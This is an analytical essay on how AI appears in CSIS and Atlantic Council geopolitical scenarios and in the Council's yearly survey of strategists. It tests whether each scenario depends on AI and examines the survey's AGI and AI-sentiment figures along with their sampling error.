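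The commenters mostly dispute the military part. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Soviet Union perhaps became more formidable during its decades of stagnation, and thinks China could do the same in both military power and technology. Bonny Lin of CSIS thinks Beijing might have to spend more on security because of threats abroad and unrest at home. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, asks whether China will put technological dominance ahead of its citizens' consumption, which would mean more conflict with much of the world.

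This scenario fails the removal test. Alterman names autonomous systems once, as an example of what the Chinese military is developing, and the passage would work as well without them. Technology restrictions contribute to the slowdown, and in practice they cover the advanced chips used for AI, but Alterman does not specify the technology. China would still have its aging population and its property crisis without the restrictions.

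AI could still matter a great deal to this future. Two of the causes Alterman lists, a shrinking workforce and weak productivity, are problems that AI might relieve, as Burrows had suggested in 2016 for aging countries in general. If it relieved them on a large scale, China might not stall. Alterman does not consider this possibility, and none of the four commenters, all invited for their knowledge of China or Asia, raises it. The removal test cannot detect this kind of omission, because a scenario can fail the test and still depend on an unstated assumption that AI will have modest effects.

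CSIS's *U.S. Global Leadership Falters* describes a United States that decides its foreign commitments cost too much. Many Americans think their country has gained too little from the international order it leads, and the federal government planned to spend $7.3 trillion in 2025 while taking in $5.5 trillion. Alterman expects the United States to stay strong in the western Pacific, where both parties want to counter China, and to pay less attention to the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. Europe would have to defend itself, and old rivalries there could return. Russia, China and regional powers would move in where the United States pulled back. Trade would become more regional, and governments and companies would have to hedge their bets.

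The experts argue about the politics here, too. James Goldgeier of American University thinks the threats facing Europe might unite it instead. Jude Blanchette of the research organization RAND suggests that Russia and China could drift apart if the United States opposed them less, since hostility to American leadership holds them together. Eliot Cohen of CSIS expects instability on a scale unknown since the 1930s.

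AI appears in neither the scenario nor the comments. The retreat in the scenario comes from voters' attitudes and a strained budget. Only Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute discusses technology. She doubts that the United States could stay dominant without leading, partly because it needs allies to restrict China's access to technology. In her argument, leadership determines who controls technology. In a scenario driven by AI, technology would also have to affect leadership, and neither Schake nor Alterman suggests such an effect.

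### Forgery and disinformation in *Trust Fails*

The third scenario, CSIS's *Trust Fails*, is different because technology causes the change. Alterman starts by arguing that people underrate how technology lets strangers trust each other. A customer can order from an unknown seller in another country and be fairly confident that the goods will arrive, because sellers who cheat lose their reputation and access to the platform. Identity documents contain biometric data, banks have mostly abandoned paper that criminals could forge, and anyone with a phone can check facts against huge databases.

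He then describes two ways technology could undo this, the first of which is forgery. Deepfakes, which are audio and video of people saying or doing things they never did, are "just the beginning". People could also use computing power to create false records that build or ruin a reputation, or to invent organizations and events. A few forgeries could do wide damage. If an enemy alters part of a government's employment database, every entry in it becomes suspect.

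The second is distribution. Social media algorithms favor whatever keeps users engaged, so a false story that causes outrage spreads further than its correction. Hostile groups can also run their own algorithms, which produce vast amounts of disinformation "with relative autonomy" and let the groups test many versions.

The damage begins with trade. If buyers and sellers can no longer trust records, governments inspect more shipments and raise tariffs, companies pay more to verify identities, and growth slows. Small firms suffer most because they can't afford the checks. Citizens lose confidence in their institutions and become more polarized, which makes it harder for governments to cooperate abroad. Governments that suspect each other of using technology to weaken them may retaliate, which destroys more trust. Alterman ends with a poorer, less peaceful world with stronger criminal networks.

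He never uses the term AI in his own text. He writes of "advanced technology", "computing power" and "algorithms", and the commenters make the connection to AI explicit. Greg Allen, director of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, argues that recording an event has long been much easier than forging a good recording of one, but that this was not so 150 years ago and may become less true again. Technical methods can still usually detect AI alterations, though this gets harder every day, and human eyes and ears are no longer enough. A recording will therefore count as evidence only if people can trace who has handled it since it was made.

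Christopher Byrd of RAND expects a race between forgers and detectors, and thinks forging tools may spread faster. There could then be periods with no credible way to verify anything. Companies with AI expertise will build detection tools, but other countries may not want American companies to decide what is real. Alterman expects a loss of trust to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, since good digital defenses are expensive, but Byrd suggests that middle-income countries may be the most exposed. Rich countries will have the best detection tools, and the poorest may rely less on contracts and records. Middle-income countries could depend on records without being able to tell which are forged.

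Will Carter, who works on responsible AI at Accenture Federal Services, writes mostly about subjects other than AI. Carter worries that without rigorous journalism the public will be left with anecdotes, and that quantum computers could break the encryption that online trade depends on. Carter also notes the irony that countries that protect their citizens least from government intrusion often have more controls on the malicious use of technology. Rules strong enough to protect trust may also give governments powers they can abuse.

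### Whether trust would fail without AI

The removal test is harder to apply here than to the other six CSIS scenarios, because much of the story would still work without AI. People can write disinformation themselves, and hackers can alter a database with ordinary tools. Social media feeds use machine learning, a form of AI, but outrage would spread without such sophisticated ranking. Carter's quantum computers would be another way to cause the same collapse. Suzanne Spaulding, a CSIS adviser who also commented, adds that trust in institutions can erode without a major incident.

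On the other hand, lies, hackers and social media all existed during the years when, by Alterman's account, technology was raising trust between strangers, and they evidently weren't enough to reverse that trend. AI has since made convincing forgeries easy to make and allowed software to produce disinformation in bulk. Without AI, the political half of the scenario would probably look much the same, since polarization has plenty of other causes. The economic half, in which companies stop trusting records and trade slows, would be much less likely. *Trust Fails* therefore partly passes the test, the only one of the seven scenarios to do so.

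Byrd's comment points to an uncertainty about AI that could have served as a scenario axis in a fuller treatment. Commerce can go on much as before if detection keeps up with forgery, but trust fails if detection falls behind. Alterman wrote only the second of these futures.

The AI in this scenario is also limited. People use it to deceive other people, and a fairly modest system can make a convincing fake. AGI does not appear in the written text of either the 2020 or the 2025 set. Autonomous systems appear once in each set, both times as military equipment. The 2025 scenarios extend to 2035, but nobody in them loses a job to AI or uses it for scientific research, and no government gains a lead over its rivals by building a better model.

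Even this limited role is hard to attribute to ChatGPT. CSIS had warned about AI-generated fakes in about 2019, and six of the eight works it recommends for further reading on *Trust Fails* date from 2022 or earlier, including a January 2020 article on deepfakes. But ChatGPT may have influenced the passage about software that writes and tests disinformation, because that passage fits the language models of the 2020s better than anything earlier.

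Covid-19 was months old when Brannen's team built recovery from it into the logic of all four scenarios. ChatGPT had been public for two and a half years when Alterman's three scenarios appeared in 2025, but neither it nor its successors had a similar role in them. The pandemic is absent from all three. Authors evidently revise their drivers when the world changes. But a pandemic that closes borders and shrinks economies matters to a specialist in international politics at once, while the effects of a new technology on the balance of power are slower and easier to leave to someone else.

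## AI in the Atlantic Council's scenarios for 2030 and 2035

Global Foresight has contained two sets of long-range scenarios, one published before ChatGPT's release and one after. The first, from December 2021, presents three visions of what ten current trends could produce by 2030. The second, from February 2025, describes three worlds in 2035. Both sets look roughly ten years ahead, so they are easier to compare than the CSIS scenarios of 2020 and 2025. In the earlier set, automation largely brings about one of the three worlds, although it is never called AI. In the later set, AI appears by name in two worlds and causes an important event in one of them.

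### The ten trends in *Welcome to 2030*

Burrows and Agachi argued in *Welcome to 2030* that Covid-19 had mostly sped up changes already under way. Before describing any futures, they listed ten trends that could push the world in one direction or another. Four of the ten mention AI or automation.

| Trend | What Burrows and Agachi wrote about AI or automation |
|---|---|
| 1. Fast but unequal vaccination | Nothing |
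| 2. Technology as a "double-edged sword" | Automation will make jobs less secure in the long term |
| 3. Deglobalization | Nothing |
| 4. Disorder within countries | The pandemic led some employers to buy robots instead of hiring, which could increase inequality |
| 5. Several great powers, weak international institutions | Nothing |
| 6. US-China competition over climate technology | Nothing |
| 7. Middle powers that avoid taking sides | Nothing |
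| 8. Europe's wish for strategic autonomy | The European Union is trying to set standards for AI |
| 9. Hedging between the US and China in Asia | Nothing |
| 10. Foreign involvement in civil wars, and cyberattacks | AI and other new technologies could make the internet less secure |

None of the trends is specifically about AI, and the entry on technology is mostly about working from home. Under the tenth trend, Burrows and Agachi cite an earlier Atlantic Council report on cybersecurity that described three possible futures, including one in which new technologies such as AI lead to an arms race and general insecurity. They therefore knew of this scenario when they wrote their general outlook.

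### Automation and the worlds of 2030

Burrows and Agachi described all three worlds in the same order, starting with underlying drivers and triggers, then six kinds of consequence, and finally eight regions. One of the six kinds is innovation, where AI would obviously fit. But in the full text, which the Atlantic Council reissued as a PDF in April 2022, none of the three descriptions mentions AI.

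In Cold War II, with a Twist, the United States and China come close to war over Taiwan. China falls behind in making advanced technology, and the US government tries to weaken it further with tariffs and limits on chip exports. Believing China is weak, the United States formally recognizes Taiwan in 2025. China seizes some small islands in the South China Sea, and Chinese and Russian cyberattacks shut down the subways in Washington and New York. The twist is that most European and Asian allies refuse to join in, and the European Union helps organize a peace conference.

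Technology is part of the cause here, since China's difficulties with it encourage the United States to take risks, but removing AI would not change the scenario. Burrows and Agachi say chips are important because they are used in climate-related products such as high-powered sensors. They also don't connect the cyberattacks with AI, although they warned under the tenth trend that AI could give attackers new tools.

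In A World Transformed by Climate Shocks, floods displace more than a million people around New York, and a typhoon closes factories in China's Pearl River Delta for four months. In response, the United States, Europe and China speed up their emissions cuts and share climate technology, and the danger of a US-China war recedes. AI and automation play no part in these events.

In A Democratic Renaissance, employers decide in 2021 and 2022 that they have relied too much on people, and they race to automate. Low-skilled workers' wages rise at first, but then their employers no longer need them. Automation spreads to more complex work, and many people give up looking for a job. In the United States, this feeds populism on both the left and the right. A million people who are unemployed or fear for their jobs march on Washington, and the march ends in a deadly clash with armed right-wing groups.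 A fragile centrist coalition then passes a smaller version of the New Deal, with more training programs and more federal oversight of education. Businesses admit that they automated too much and promise to retrain their workers.

Europe follows a milder course. Automation suits countries with low birth rates and aging populations, and small countries with generous welfare systems cope best. Some governments give citizens a legal right to several months off work to learn new skills. As inequality declines, people regain confidence in democracy.

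This scenario depends on automation. Without the job losses it causes, there would be no march of the unemployed and much less pressure for a new social contract. Other causes also contribute. Inequality had grown before and during the pandemic, and an economic slowdown in China gives Western leaders more confidence in their own system.

It is less clear whether AI causes the job losses in the scenario. Burrows and Agachi list "robotics and automation" among their trends, and low-skilled workers lose their jobs first, which sounds more like warehouse machines than frontier AI. Automation later spreads to complex work, which fits AI better, but Burrows and Agachi do not describe the machines or software that would do that work.

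In Burrows's 2016 scenario Fragmented World, similar job losses led governments to harden their borders. Automation advances in both scenarios, and the main uncertainty is political. The same technological change can evidently lead to opposite futures, depending on how governments respond.

### One-year scenarios in the editions for 2022 to 2024

The Atlantic Council also uses the word "scenario" for short forecasts of single events in the coming year, most of them with an estimated probability. Burrows and Robert Manning wrote twelve risks and twelve opportunities for the first edition. They gave a low probability to the opportunity that the world powers would cooperate on rules for AI. They expected AI to be everywhere within the decade, and noted that American, European, Japanese and Chinese statements on AI ethics largely agreed but that nobody had put the shared principles into practice.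 They gave a medium probability to the risk that the world would split into rival digital blocs with different standards for AI, robotics and other technologies. Both scenarios treated AI mainly as something for governments to regulate.

The 2023 edition has no scenarios set ten years ahead. The heads of the Council's sixteen programs and centers wrote its one-year forecasts. Lloyd Whitman, who led the technology center, wrote two, neither of them about AI. The risk he identified was that American efforts to hold back Chinese technology would cause a dispute with Europe, and the opportunity was an easier path to residence for foreign science graduates. The forecasts went online in January 2023, so ChatGPT was probably too new to have much influence on them.

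That edition also has a paragraph describing two futures for democracy, drawn from its survey responses. In one, nationalism, populism and social media weaken democracy, and a more autocratic United States weakens it further. In the other, a democratic United States and healthier communication platforms strengthen it. Neither future involves AI, and the paragraph is too short to explain how one event would lead to another.

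The 2024 edition included a one-year scenario devoted to AI, "AI goes mainstream—and spreads everywhere". Peter Engelke and Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, wrote that year's list and classed the scenario as an opportunity. They expected AI to move into cars, household appliances and more capable robots, and chatbots to replace ordinary web search. They cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise world economic output by 7 percent over ten years. They also warned that AI would disrupt the many elections of 2024, and noted that Microsoft researchers had already found Chinese-controlled accounts using it to influence American voters.

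The entry just before it, the first opportunity on the Atlantic Council's list, is about the same elections. Engelke and Saffo hoped that voters would reaffirm their support for democracy, and they named online disinformation as one of the obstacles. They did not mention AI, so readers have to combine the two entries to judge whether it would spoil this opportunity.

### The smallpox plot in "The reluctant international order"

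Engelke and Saffo returned to ten-year scenarios in 2025, with Greg Lindsay as a third author. In their first scenario, the international order that the United States and its allies built after 1945 survives but does not recover its old strength. Governments keep cooperating, often unwillingly, because they find that the alternative would be worse for them. A negotiated peace ends the war in Ukraine in 2026, leaving Russia badly weakened, and China does not attack Taiwan. World trade continues to grow despite tariff wars, helped by regional agreements such as Africa's free-trade area.

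AI first appears in the scenario in 2029, when a secretive doomsday cult uses it with synthetic biology to develop a deadlier, more contagious strain of smallpox. National intelligence services and Interpol stop the plot at the last minute. The threat frightens even rival powers into jointly creating an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the combination of AI and biotechnology. Its members include governments, technology companies and scientific organizations.

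This is the largest role AI has by name in either set of Atlantic Council scenarios. AI helps to create the danger and then becomes one of the things the new agency oversees. Engelke and colleagues may have had general-purpose models in mind, since they write that governments also turned to companies that develop "major AI platforms", but a specialized biological tool would fit the story too. The outcome recalls the forecast by Burrows and Manning, who thought it unlikely that the world powers would soon agree on rules for AI. In this scenario, an agreement comes only after a near-catastrophe and covers only one use of the technology.

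The international order would probably survive without AI. Engelke and colleagues give several other reasons for its survival: China and Russia never form a real military alliance, American power discourages an attack on Taiwan, and multinational companies press governments to keep trading. The plot comes after most of these have taken effect, and Engelke and colleagues present it as the clearest demonstration that rivals still need each other. In the introduction to the Atlantic Council's 2025 edition, Engelke summarized this world as one in which the order has "managed to muddle through" and did not mention the plot or AI.

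A terrorist plot of this kind does not strictly need AI either. Engelke and colleagues compare the cult to Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked people in Japan with sarin gas in 1995. In Burrows's Strange Bedfellows (2016), terrorists with biotechnology were already enough to make rival states cooperate. AI makes the virus more dangerous, which strengthens the case for creating a new agency. Without AI, this world would be broadly the same but might lack its most important new institution, so AI partly passes the removal test.

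Engelke and colleagues could have given AI much more weight by having the cult release the virus. They suggest that a pandemic of this kind might kill hundreds of millions of people, and in their scenario the intelligence services prevent it only at the last minute. A release would have led to a very different 2035. The contest between people who use AI to make such weapons and people who try to stop them was therefore uncertain and important enough to serve as a scenario axis, but Engelke and colleagues wrote only the future in which the defenders win.

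### AI in the background of the other two worlds

In "China ascendant", China becomes the most influential country because the United States turns inward while the Chinese economy recovers. Xi Jinping finds a way to reward innovation without loosening the Communist Party's political control. China uses sabotage, propaganda and cyber operations to push Taiwan into a settlement in 2030 without firing a shot. American allies begin to hedge, and Japan and South Korea consider building nuclear weapons. China also places more of its candidates in technical standards bodies and weakens the protection of human rights at the United Nations.

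Engelke and colleagues do not mention AI in this scenario. The omission is surprising, since China leads in technology by 2035 and can track ordinary people's communications around the world. Burrows had connected AI with both Chinese surveillance and the US-China contest in 2019. AI clearly fails the removal test, because an author who thought it would decide which country led the world would have had to mention it here, if only to explain how China caught up.

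A year later, two of the Council's economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, made such a connection in a comment the Council published on the 2026 survey. They argued that China would probably not overtake the American economy by 2036. Most of their reasons were familiar, such as China's property slump and aging population, but they also noted that the United States was receiving the vast majority of the world's investment in AI. If they are right about the importance of this investment, "China ascendant" needs an explanation of how China overcame the American lead in AI, or why that lead did not matter.

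In "Climate of fear", the climate changes faster than scientists predicted. By 2035, its effects have temporarily or permanently displaced about 150 million people. Governments respond with walls and stricter border controls. India fortifies its borders with Bangladesh and Myanmar, which leads to a standoff in South Asia. Heat and storms disrupt elections, and governments and private groups begin experimenting with reflecting sunlight back into space.

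AI affects this world mainly by using electricity. Data centers add to energy demand, which grows faster than renewable supply, and some technology companies invest in nuclear power to supply themselves. But AI is only one of many causes of the rising demand. Old coal plants also stay open because they are expensive to close, and higher interest rates hold back wind farms in places exposed to storms. Without AI, this world might be slightly cooler, but it would still have the migrants and the walls.

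The Indian government may also use AI at its border, where it deploys drones and other "autonomous enforcement technologies". These make an existing policy easier to carry out. The government adopts the policy because it believes voters want it, and also enforces it with fences and guards. AI therefore fails the removal test here too, although the scenario does include a causal link between AI and energy use.

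### The two sets compared

| World | Published | Main cause of change | Part played by AI or automation | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War II, with a Twist | December 2021 | American pressure on China and recognition of Taiwan | None | AI fails |
| A World Transformed by Climate Shocks | December 2021 | Extreme weather in the United States, Europe and China | None | AI fails |
| A Democratic Renaissance | December 2021 | Job losses and inequality, then a new social contract | Automation eliminates jobs | Automation passes; unclear for AI |
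| The reluctant international order | February 2025 | The high cost of refusing to cooperate | AI helps a cult make a weapon, and governments create an agency in response | AI partly passes |
| China ascendant | February 2025 | American withdrawal and Chinese recovery | None | AI fails |
| Climate of fear | February 2025 | Rapid climate change and migration | AI uses electricity; autonomous systems guard a border | AI fails |

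AI is more visible in the 2025 scenarios than in the 2021 ones, but it is hard to say that it is more important. Automation reshapes the politics of whole countries in the 2021 set, while AI in the 2025 set has its largest effect through one failed plot and is otherwise mostly part of the setting. Neither set includes AGI or has scenarios that differ because AI developed differently.

The later set also does not simply assume powerful AI in every future, since removing it would change very little in two of its three stories. In its description of the set, the Atlantic Council attributes the three worlds to China's rise, worsening climate change and an evolving international order.

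Unlike the 2030 scenarios, the 2035 scenarios also don't include job losses from automation. The average American's wages stagnate in "China ascendant", but Engelke and colleagues blame a weak economy and dysfunctional politics. The change of authors explains the omission better than the release of ChatGPT, which is unlikely to have made people worry less about automation. Burrows, who had long written about automation and jobs, did not work on the 2035 scenarios.

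ChatGPT more plausibly influenced the smallpox plot and the data centers, since Engelke and colleagues write that people already feared AI's demand for energy in the mid-2020s. But Saffo's arrival could also have brought more AI into the series. Climate change had much the same role in both sets, and both even include a typhoon that stops production in the Pearl River Delta for months. In 2021, Burrows and Agachi expected such disasters to bring the great powers together, but in 2025 their successors expected them to turn people against one another.

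### Interviews instead of scenarios in the 2026 edition

The next edition, *Global Foresight 2036*, has no scenarios. Its third component is a chapter called "AI and the future", with edited excerpts from video interviews with the Council's technology experts. The chapter is six pages long, compared with seventeen for the three worlds. In the introduction, Engelke calls the interviews new to the series but does not say why the scenarios are gone. Video may have been a better way to reach readers online.

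The change gave AI its own chapter for the first time, but it also removed the part of the report in which the authors had to work out how AI would affect everything else. Suppose one expert predicts that AI will make workers far more productive by 2036, and another predicts that China will attack Taiwan before then. Both may have good reasons, but factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war could cut off the supply that the first prediction depends on. Fear of falling behind in AI might also lead China to attack sooner, or its opponents' lead in AI might deter it from attacking.

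A scenario writer has to choose one possibility and follow it through. If chip shipments stop, for example, the writer must decide which countries' AI companies suffer most, what happens to trade, and whether electricity demand falls because there are no chips for the new data centers. "Climate of fear" does this on a modest scale, connecting AI to energy use, energy use to emissions, and emissions to migration. An expert interviewed about AI may discuss war or climate very well, but does not have to make the answer agree with the report's other predictions about them.

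The survey in the same edition covers AI, war, trade and climate together, but it cannot replace a scenario either. Its answers can show whether people who expect one event are more likely to expect another, but not how the first would cause the second or whether respondents had considered the two together.

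## AI in the Atlantic Council's yearly survey of strategists

The Atlantic Council has surveyed strategists late each year since 2022 about the world ten years ahead. It repeats some questions from year to year, so the survey is the only part of Global Foresight with numbers on AI that readers can compare over time. Most respondents to the latest survey expect AGI within a decade, and most think AI will do the world more good than harm. But when asked for the biggest threat to global prosperity, more than twice as many name a war between major powers as name disruption by technology.

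### The respondents

The Council recruits respondents from its own network, according to Engelke's introduction to the 2026 edition. When it released the first results, the Atlantic Council (2023) described its respondents as people who "assess geopolitics, economics, and the future of global affairs for a living". Neither description mentions knowledge of AI.

| Edition | Survey period | Respondents | Countries | US citizens |
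|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autumn 2022 | 167 | 30 | 60% |
| 2024 | November 2023 | 288 | 48 | 60% |
| 2025 | November 15 to December 2, 2024 | 357 | 60 | 55% |
| 2026 | November 14 to December 5, 2025 | 447 | 72 | 52% |

The respondents have become older and more international. About 60 percent were over 50 in the first survey, compared with 66 percent in the second and roughly three-quarters in the latest. Three-quarters were men in both the first survey and the latest. They work for companies, universities, nonprofits and governments, or as independent consultants, and no one sector dominates.

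Hardly any of the survey's respondents are Chinese. The Atlantic Council's citizenship tables for 2023 and 2025 include no Chinese citizens, and the 2026 table lists one. The survey's forecasts about Chinese technology therefore come almost entirely from people outside China. The figures cover only human respondents, although the Council also put some of the questions to chatbots for the 2026 edition.

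### The questions about AI and technology

The Council changes its questions a little from year to year. The table lists the main questions on AI and digital technology, slightly shortened, with the share of respondents who gave each answer. "No figure" means the Council's written findings contain no result for that year, though the Council may still have asked the question.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
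|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI exist in ten years? | 57% yes | No figure | No figure | 58% yes |
| Will AI, on balance, have a positive or negative effect on global affairs over the next ten years? | Not asked | 51% positive, 38% negative | 58% positive, 29% negative | 56% positive, 32% negative |
| What is the single biggest threat to global prosperity? (Answer: job losses and economic disruption due to advances in technology such as AI) | Not asked | No figure | 6% | 14% |
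| Will AI make lethal decisions on battlefields without a human? | Not asked | No figure | No figure | 73% yes |
| In which field will global cooperation grow most? (Answer: technology governance) | 14% | About 14% | No figure | 20% |
| Will the United States lead the world in technological innovation? | 54% yes | 63% yes | 58% yes | 47% yes |
| Will social media have a negative effect? | 53% yes, on democracies | 81% yes, on global affairs | No figure | No figure |
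| Will quantum computers that beat ordinary ones at everyday tasks be on the market? | 62% yes | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Will fully self-driving vehicles be on the roads of at least one country? | 68% yes | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Some rows compare questions that differed between surveys. In the first survey, respondents could tick every field in which they expected the United States to dominate. By 2026 they were evidently choosing one leading power for each field, and 44 percent chose China for technological innovation. The fall from 58 to 47 percent may therefore be partly due to the new format. The two questions on social media also differ, since one is about democracies and the other about global affairs.

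### AGI before and after ChatGPT

The Council asked about AGI in its first survey, in the autumn of 2022. ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30, so the Council had probably already written the questions, and even late respondents can't have used ChatGPT for long. ChatGPT therefore didn't bring about one of the five signs that AI is a discrete driver, namely that AI has survey questions of its own.

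The first survey defined AGI as "computers and machines exhibiting human-like intelligence and creativity" and asked whether it would exist by 2033. Of the 141 people who answered, 57 percent agreed, most of them only "somewhat". Another 31 percent disagreed, and 11 percent didn't know. By comparison, 35 percent of respondents expected greenhouse gas emissions to have peaked by 2033.

The Atlantic Council's survey included a separate question about AGI. The Council gave the answer, a forecast that machines would soon think like people, only part of one paragraph, under a finding about the dangers facing democracies, though it could have been the survey's main news. The Council grouped AGI with quantum computers and self-driving vehicles as three disruptive technologies that would bring both benefits and problems, and it advised democracies to regulate all three in line with their values.

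Three years later, the result had hardly changed. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2036. This is surprising because the target date had moved from 2033 to 2036, so the share should have grown even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, someone who in 2022 expected AGI to arrive in 2035 would have said no to 2033 but yes to 2036. Taken at face value, the two results mean that the dates people expected slipped by about three years, while ChatGPT and its successors were appearing.

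A stricter definition may explain this. A chatbot that writes passable poems might meet the first survey's definition of AGI, but the latest definition requires a system to equal people "across any task". Respondents may have become more confident about AI but then faced a harder question. The first survey also had only 141 answers, compared with 447 in the latest, so the comparison could have missed a real rise of almost ten points. The two results offer no evidence that ChatGPT changed respondents' expectations of AGI, but they don't rule it out.

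Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Council's technology programs and previously worked on AI policy at the National Science Foundation, is more cautious than the majority. In a comment the Council published with the result, she accepts that each generation of models performs better but doubts that training on more data with more computing power will necessarily lead to "true artificial thinking". She also finds it very uncertain which approach would, or whether such abilities are possible at all.

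This disagreement is weaker than it seems, because deBlanc-Knowles gives no probability. A respondent could think AGI more likely than not by 2036 and still agree that nobody can be sure. The comment also seems to use a different standard. The survey's definition is about what a system can do, whereas "true artificial thinking" is about how the system does it. A system might match people at every task without thinking in the sense deBlanc-Knowles means.

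### Hopes and worries about AI

The Council first asked about AI's overall effect in November 2023, after a year of public argument over chatbots and superintelligence. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 51 percent of respondents expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on global affairs, and 38 percent expected a negative one. Respondents were far more pessimistic about social media.

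Older respondents were much more positive about AI than younger ones. Among those over 50, 56 percent expected AI to have good effects and 33 percent expected bad ones. Among those under 50, 39 percent expected good effects and 52 percent bad ones. Aylward and colleagues suggest that people who grew up with digital technology may see its dangers more clearly, or that younger people, who tend to have more junior jobs, may fear automation more. Respondents in the private sector were much more positive than the rest. Men were more positive than women, who were evenly split.

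Respondents aged 50 and over outnumber younger ones by about two to one, so they largely determine the overall result. If half the respondents in 2023 had been under 50, and each age group had answered as it did, about 48 percent would have been positive about AI and 43 percent negative.

*Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the positive share had risen to 58 percent a year later. The introduction lists this among the few cheerful results, but none of the ten main findings is about AI. In the 2024 edition, AI had shared the ninth finding with social media. In the 2026 edition, the fourth finding is almost entirely about AI. Growing optimism among respondents can't explain this greater prominence, since the positive share slipped to 56 percent that year. The new finding begins with the AGI forecast, although a similar forecast had been available since the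 first survey.

Aylward and colleagues note that the share of respondents who expect AI to have a negative effect rose from 29 to 32 percent in the last year. They suggest that opinion of AI could follow opinion of social media, which people welcomed fifteen or twenty years ago and now mostly dislike. The longer series gives this little support so far, since the share was higher two years earlier, at 38 percent in 2023.

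The Council's article omits one of the most lopsided results on AI. Felton reports in *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*, on the popular science site IFLScience, that 73 percent of respondents expect AI to make lethal decisions on battlefields without a human. More expect this than expect AGI, which makes sense, since a drone can choose a target without matching people at every task. The CSIS scenarios also presented AI in war as a matter of autonomous weapons, the kind of AI that defense specialists have thought about longest.

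The question about threats to prosperity comes closest to measuring how much respondents think AI matters compared with everything else. In the 2026 edition, 30 percent chose war between major powers, 17 percent chose climate change, and 14 percent chose job losses and economic disruption caused by technology such as AI, up from 6 percent a year earlier. The technology option covers only economic harm, so respondents who worried most about AI-made weapons or losing control of AI had no obvious reason to choose it.

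### Sampling error

Some of these changes could be due to chance. If each year's respondents were a random sample from a large population of strategists, the results would vary from year to year even if nobody in that population changed their mind, because each sample would include different people. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* of *n* respondents, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

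The standard error is 2.6 percentage points for the 2025 edition, in which 58 percent of 357 respondents were positive about AI, and 2.3 points for the 2026 edition, in which 56 percent of 447 were. The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or 3.5 points. The positive share fell by 2 points, about 0.6 standard errors, and a change of that size often occurs by chance.

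The gap between positive and negative answers requires a slightly different formula, because a respondent who switches from one to the other changes both shares. If *p* is the positive share and *q* the negative share, the standard error of the gap is √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*). This is 4.7 points for the 2025 edition, 4.3 for the 2026 edition, and 6.4 for the change in the gap from one edition to the next.

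| Answer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect will be positive | 58% | 56% | −2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| AI's effect will be negative | 29% | 32% | +3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 29 points | 24 points | −5 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Technology is the biggest threat to prosperity | 6% | 14% | +8 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
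| Major-power war is the biggest threat to prosperity | 28% | 30% | +2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Statisticians usually take a change seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty. In the table, only the rise in worry about technological disruption exceeds that threshold. It went from about 21 respondents to about 63, a change of 3.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in ten thousand tries. Chance could easily have produced the growth in negative views that Aylward and colleagues point out.

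The earlier change, between the 2024 and 2025 editions, is harder to dismiss as chance. The negative share fell from 38 to 29 percent (2.4 standard errors), and the positive share rose by 1.8 standard errors. The positive share's lead over the negative share widened from 13 to 29 points (2.2 standard errors). If respondents' general opinion of AI has changed since 2023, it has probably become more favorable.

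These calculations assume that every respondent answered every question, but in the first survey 26 of the 167 respondents gave no answer on AGI. If the same proportion had skipped the question on prosperity in both later surveys, the rise would still be about 3.6 standard errors, which is too large for sampling error in the ordinary sense to explain.

### Why the respondents are not a random sample

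A standard error measures only the variation that comes from random sampling, and the Council does not choose its respondents at random. They are people in its network who chose to take part. Felton calls them a self-selecting group and advises readers to treat the results with caution. The Council's articles also give no response rate, so readers don't know what share of the people it approached answered.

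In a similar exercise, *Being Human in 2035*, Imagining the Digital Future asked experts how AI would affect essential human qualities. It described the result as a "nonscientific canvassing" based on a non-random sample. The Atlantic Council is less open about this limitation. It publishes useful details about its respondents but sometimes uses the language of random sampling. In the 2024 edition, Aylward and colleagues reported that pessimism about the next decade did not differ by a "statistically significant" amount between groups.

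When respondents choose whether to take part, a survey's results can change even if nobody changes their mind. The share of respondents over 50 grew from two-thirds to three-quarters, which would have raised the share with a positive view of AI by about 1.5 points if each age group had kept its 2023 views. That is almost as large as the two-point fall in the latest survey. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would have the same imbalance.

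A change in who answered could well also explain some of the rise from 6 to 14 percent, but probably not all of it. Suppose that 40 percent of the respondents who work on technology see technological disruption as the biggest threat, and that only 4 percent of the others do. The overall result is 6 percent if one respondent in 18 works on technology, and 14 percent if five in 18 do. The Council's technology staff might have raised that share by encouraging their contacts to take part, for example. But to explain the whole rise, the share would have to grow from one in 18 to more than a quarter within a year, and no evidence suggests that it did.

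A more serious difficulty is that respondents had to name the *single* biggest threat, so one answer could gain only if others lost. Climate change fell to about half its share in the previous two surveys, and protectionism fell from 14 to 5 percent even though President Trump had just raised tariffs around the world. A respondent who had always considered AI the second-biggest threat might have moved it to first place merely because climate change seemed less urgent. The survey shows that technology rose in the ranking of threats, but not necessarily that people feared it more.

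The growing interest in technology governance may also reflect a decline in another answer. In the latest survey, 20 percent of respondents expected global cooperation to grow most in technology governance, up from about 14 percent two years earlier. Over the same period, the share who chose climate change fell from 49 to 19 percent. Most of that loss went to other fields, but a small part of it would be enough to explain technology's gain.

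However, the Council probably reaches many of the same people each year, which would make a comparison between years more reliable than one between two separate samples. A rise in concern about technological disruption is also plausible, since AI companies were openly pursuing AGI by 2025. The rise is therefore likely to be real within the Council's network. It is not good evidence that strategists in general became more concerned, and still less that the danger itself has grown.

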